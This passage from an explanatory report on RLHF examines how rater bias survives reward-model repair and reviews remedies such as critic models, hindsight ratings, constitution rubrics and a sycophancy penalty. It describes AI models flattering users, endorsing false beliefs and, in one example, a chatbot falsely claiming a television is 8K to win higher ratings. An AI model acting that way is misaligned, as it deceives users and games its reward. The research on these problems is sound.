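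### What a perfect repair leaves in place

A perfect repair makes $\hat d$ equal to $h$, so the fit error disappears. Rater bias is $h - s$, which doesn't contain $\hat d$, so no change to the reward model can affect it.

A simulation in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this. True quality depended on one feature, but the simulated raters also rewarded two others that didn't affect quality. The researchers fitted a reward model of exactly the right form to 100,000 of these raters' choices. Its effects on the policy closely matched those predicted for a model that had learned all of the raters' weights, including those on the two irrelevant features.

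In the worked example, stronger optimisation can hide the benefit of repairing the reward model perfectly. At $\beta = 10$, the policy still writes the longer answer 98% of the time with the repaired reward. The remaining bias is also harder to notice, because the repaired model passes every test that compares it with its raters.

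## Correcting ratings that are wrong in themselves

When raters depart from the standard, collecting more ratings from the same people only makes the reward reproduce their mistake more accurately. In the worked example, where raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time and experts 40%, the rater bias stays at 0.81 however many ratings the developer collects. Majority votes increase the bias, because a majority of 25 raters would pick the longer answer 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters 98%.

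Correcting wrong ratings requires information that the ratings lack. This information can come from asking raters a better question, using better-informed raters, observing the consequences of a response, or applying a written principle. Each of these can introduce its own errors.

### Changing the question or the rater

Instructions to raters are the easiest thing to change. Coyne contrasts a question about what the rater knows, "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?", with one about the community's views, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" A rater who has been choosing the more pleasant answer because nobody mentioned truth might choose differently if asked about it. Coyne notes that researchers still need to measure how much instructions change ratings.

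Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments outside chat in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. People compared clips of a vehicle in a simple game, where it loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. One clip may collect more points while the other shows better driving, so two raters who want the same thing can choose differently if they read the question differently.

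Training people to judge by one criterion brought their choices close to it. Changing only the wording had weaker effects, which were significant only for some criteria and settings. When trained people applied the criterion in a new setting, their choices matched no single criterion, possibly because the task had tired them. If chat raters behave similarly, an extra sentence of instruction may do little, and training should use the kind of material that raters will judge.

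For factual questions, Coyne recommends choosing raters for their knowledge of the field, but general expertise may not be enough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had OpenAI's contractors review code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They still missed many bugs, in part because they didn't know the particular libraries the code used.

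Experts are also too expensive to rate everything, so it helps to know which labels to show them. Influence functions, as used by Min and colleagues, can pick out suspect labels. In their sycophancy test, judges disagreed with 55 of the 100 most suspect labels and 33 of 100 random ones. In the suspect pairs, the original raters had preferred responses that included excessive apologies, a personal tone or subjective statements. The rate for random labels is high, and some of those disagreements are probably matters of taste.

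Developers can also stop people from rating answers to their own prompts. This would help if people favour agreement with their own beliefs, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. One pattern in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data fits this conjecture. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, and their net preference for the more agreeable response rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. In HH-RLHF, the same preference fell from 12.5 points to 2.9.

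The comparison is weak evidence, because the figures include agreement with claims that are true. The HH-RLHF raters also had instructions to choose as if they had written the requests, so they weren't judging as outsiders. Outsiders would know less about what the user wanted. A developer could have the person who wrote a request judge whether the answer met it, and have someone else judge whether the answer was true.

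Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest rebalancing the data so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated in cases where the user needs correcting. This could prevent a fit error in which a network learns that agreement usually wins, but it wouldn't change how often raters choose the agreeing response in any given pair.

### Showing raters what they missed

Raters who overlook an error may choose correctly once someone points it out. McAleese and colleagues tested this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of answers. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model was trained on these rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored higher. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's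 critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater judged a "flawless" answer that harshly only 6% of the time.

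The difference probably overstates the benefit. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had already claimed a problem, and a reviewer may accept a claim that is false. CriticGPT invented more bugs than people working alone did, and contractors working with it invented a number between the two. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted ratings. They warned that critics might remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

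In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI assistant that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They used 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini, each with a trusted label. The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Without help, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time.

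People still did better than the assistant on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Their majority vote was correct on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. The researchers therefore left the other sentences to the assistant and tested which parts of its output helped people with these 280. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters.

| What raters saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
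|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing raters only the evidence helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the assistant was right but misled raters when it was wrong, and overall accuracy was not significantly better than with no help. If overall accuracy with all three shown was about 70%, raters were right less than half the time when the assistant was wrong.

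When raters copy mistakes from the same assistant, they err in the same direction, so the assistant turns some label noise into rater bias. This matters more for a reward model than the raters' average accuracy does.

Accuracy was 89.3% when the assistant rated the sentences it was confident about and people rated the rest without help. It rose to 91.3% when the people were shown evidence. However, the assisted ratings came from a later round, and many of the raters may have had practice by then. In a still later round, individual raters without help reached 82.7% on the full set, and combining them with the assistant gave 90.3%, even with fewer ratings per sentence. Practice could therefore explain part of the gain from evidence. By that round, evidence made no significant difference, and the full display made raters less accurate.

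Other ways of keeping raters alert have had modest effects. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who checked an AI system's labels were right 68% of the time when they had to correct the errors they found, compared with 66% when they didn't have to.

Developers can test an assistant's fact-checking against a right answer, but on subjective ratings the assistant may just replace the raters' opinions with its own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the effect of showing people a language model's suggested labels in an experiment with 410 annotators. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but people felt more confident and often adopted them, which moved the distribution of labels toward the model's. Language models evaluated against these labels scored much higher than they did against labels from unassisted people. A developer who evaluated an assistant against labels it had influenced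 could therefore overestimate its accuracy.

### Rating after the consequences

Raters can't detect some errors from the response alone. A shopper may be happy with a chatbot's advice until the television it recommended arrives and turns out to be disappointing. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting ratings after the rater has seen the outcome, or a simulation of it.

Let $w$ be the facts that decide the outcome, such as a television's resolution, and let $U(w,y)$ be how well the user fares after acting on response $y$. In simplified notation, the value of a response as it looks immediately and with hindsight is

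$$V_{\text{now}}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b_y}\,[U(w,y)], \qquad V_{\text{later}}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\,[U(w,y)].$$

Here $b_y$ is what the rater believes after reading the response, and $P$ is the distribution a simulator draws the facts from. A response can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by changing the rater's beliefs, but it can't change $P$, because the simulator isn't given the chatbot's claims.

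Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. A chatbot that falsely claims a television is 8K scores 1 when rated during the conversation, while an honest chatbot scores 0. When rated with hindsight, the false claim scores −1. If the hindsight comes from a simulator that wrongly gives the television a 20% chance of being 8K, the false claim still scores only −0.6. Simulators can be wrong, but the chatbot can't raise its score by trying to deceive them.

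Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. During training on immediate ratings, users' satisfaction rose but their real benefit fell, whereas both rose during training on hindsight ratings. The researchers then had each of 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep the item.

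| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The top row is the most useful for diagnosing the error. Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so even a reward model that copied these ratings perfectly would have scored the better one almost the same as the other. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 measures rater bias fairly directly, because the same people judged the same conversations and only their information changed.

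The training ratings, however, came from a larger Llama model that played both the user and the simulator. The study shows that people benefit from a model trained this way, but not that hindsight ratings from people would work as well. The shopping task also has a clear requirement and a quick result, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with long or complicated consequences would need more elaborate simulation. Hindsight may not help with flattery about a poem, since the user may never learn that the praise was false.

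### Written principles and AI raters

Developers can also write principles for how a model should behave and have an AI system rate responses by them. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested whether the resulting reward follows the principles. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behaviour, such as overstating certainty. They used 89 of the items in their experiments.

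Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a set of responses on every item. Each model also ranked the same responses with the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted a reward of the form

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y),$$

where $s_k$ is the response's score on item $k$ and the weights $w_k$ are those that best predict the model's rankings.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. No person had rated any of these responses. Shapira and colleagues suggest AI feedback and explicit rules as ways to avoid inheriting raters' biases, but replacing people with AI raters does not by itself remove the problem, because an AI rater can have biases of its own even when it has written instructions against them.

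The positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma preferred sycophancy. It could partly reflect a quality that the 89 items don't cover, or scoring mistakes, since Gemma also did the scoring. Sycophancy is hard to score because agreement may be sincere, so the grader has to compare each response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed.

In an ordinary reward model, such a weight is hidden among billions of parameters, but here the researchers could see it and change it. They made the weight increasingly negative, used the new reward to choose the best of several candidate responses to each prompt, and trained the models on the chosen responses. They then asked each model to rate a text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. More negative weights substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three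 models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also narrowed for arguments. Some of the gap remained, which Gaebler and colleagues attribute partly to imprecise scoring.

They also tried a more general remedy, fixing the signs of the weights before fitting. Weights had to be zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones. The rankings still determined how much each item counted, but could no longer make an undesirable behaviour count as a merit. Results were similar to those with the original fit.

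Fixing the sign of the weight on sycophancy may not be enough without an added penalty. Suppose that, relative to an honest answer, a sycophantic one gains 0.3 for sycophancy and 0.4 for warmth but loses 0.5 for inaccuracy, so it scores 0.2 higher. If fixing the sign reduces the weight on sycophancy to zero, the sycophantic answer scores 0.1 lower. But if warmth were worth 0.6, it would still score 0.1 higher, and only a negative weight on sycophancy would put the honest answer ahead.

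A rubric can also block a bias that nobody has spotted in the weights. In another experiment, the researchers planted gender stereotypes in preference labels about job recommendations. Ordinary reward models learned the stereotypes, and policies trained with those models applied them to film recommendations too. Policies trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender benefits, so the reward could not directly represent a preference for the stereotype.

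In this case the reward model is closer to the standard because it can't fit its labels exactly. The developer has deliberately added fit error that opposes the rater bias. The same restriction would keep the model from learning anything useful that the rubric leaves out, and training pressure could shift to behaviours the rubric doesn't cover, as in reward bias substitution. Gaebler and colleagues chose from fixed sets of responses and did not run reinforcement learning, so they don't know whether the corrections would hold under stronger optimisation.

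### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that changes the reward directly. They aim to stop training from making a model more sycophantic while changing the trained policy as little as possible.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's endorsements, and $m_0$ the average over its corrections. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by $m_1/m_0$. If the developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every endorsement, training instead multiplies the odds by

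$$e^{-\beta\lambda}\,\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

The odds stay at their starting value when this factor equals 1, so the required penalty is

$$\lambda^{*} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

If training would already reduce endorsements, the penalty is zero.

Among all policies that endorse the belief no more often than the starting model does, the corrected policy has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary trained policy. One part of this divergence measures how much the two policies differ in how often they endorse the belief, and the other measures how much they differ in which endorsements and corrections they write. Penalizing every endorsement equally doesn't change the relative probabilities of any two endorsements or any two corrections, so the second part is zero. The first part is smallest when the endorsement rate falls only to the starting model's rate.

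In the earlier example where a tenth of endorsements scored 3 and the rest 0, training at $\beta = 3$ raised agreement from 50% to 98%. A penalty of 1.23 would bring it back to 50%, but over 99% of the remaining endorsements would be the ones that scored 3, because the penalty is the same for every endorsement. If those responses score highly because they are especially persuasive, users could end up worse off than with the starting model.

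The limit is also much weaker than the standard. In the earlier case where raters chose the false answer 40% of the time and experts 5%, training already reduces sycophancy, so the penalty is zero and corrects none of the rater bias.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. Sycophancy then stays at or below its starting level on average, but may rise on some prompts.

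Both versions need a detector that identifies when a user's belief is false and when a response endorses it. The grader built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which classifies whether agreement is inappropriate, matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. That may be accurate enough for measurement, but training would favour responses that the detector misclassifies, such as a hint of agreement scored as neutral. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$ sampling. Those experiments support penalties in general, but don't show that this one preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

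### The objection to overriding raters

All of these repairs move the reward away from what raters chose, so someone has to decide what to reward instead. A critic might object that the developer is replacing the raters' values with its own and calling the difference bias. Coyne warns that letting a few designers decide risks elitism and paternalism. If the raters are a representative panel with authority over the question, overruling them defeats the purpose of asking them.

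Experiments by Gaebler and colleagues give this objection some support. They changed the models' politics with the same method that reduced sycophancy, which is mathematically the same whether it removes a bias or adds one. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones by the same amount moved all three models to the right, even on topics absent from the training data. The range of political positions the method could produce was comparable to the spread among existing models.

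One reply is that leaving the ratings alone isn't neutral either, because developers choose the raters, write their instructions and decide how to combine their votes. A company that presents the result as the raters' decision may be avoiding responsibility for choices it still controls, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

The reply works best for questions of fact. If a rater picks the wrong dose of a medicine because the answer sounded confident, correcting the rating doesn't override the rater's values. Coyne thinks the developer may decide a chatbot's tone, since the developer owns the product. He favours binding input from the wider community on whether a model should take a stance in a political controversy, and the objection largely stands for that question.

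The repairs also differ in how much choice they leave raters. Evidence and hindsight let raters choose again with more information. In the shopping study, the users themselves lowered their ratings. A penalty or a fixed sign takes the choice away from raters, so it needs a stronger justification. For contested values, a representative group could write the principles, as in a variant of AI feedback called Collective Constitutional AI. Developers can also show raters evidence and consequences before overruling them. If informed raters still prefer the response the developer calls biased, the developer should reconsider whether its standard is right.
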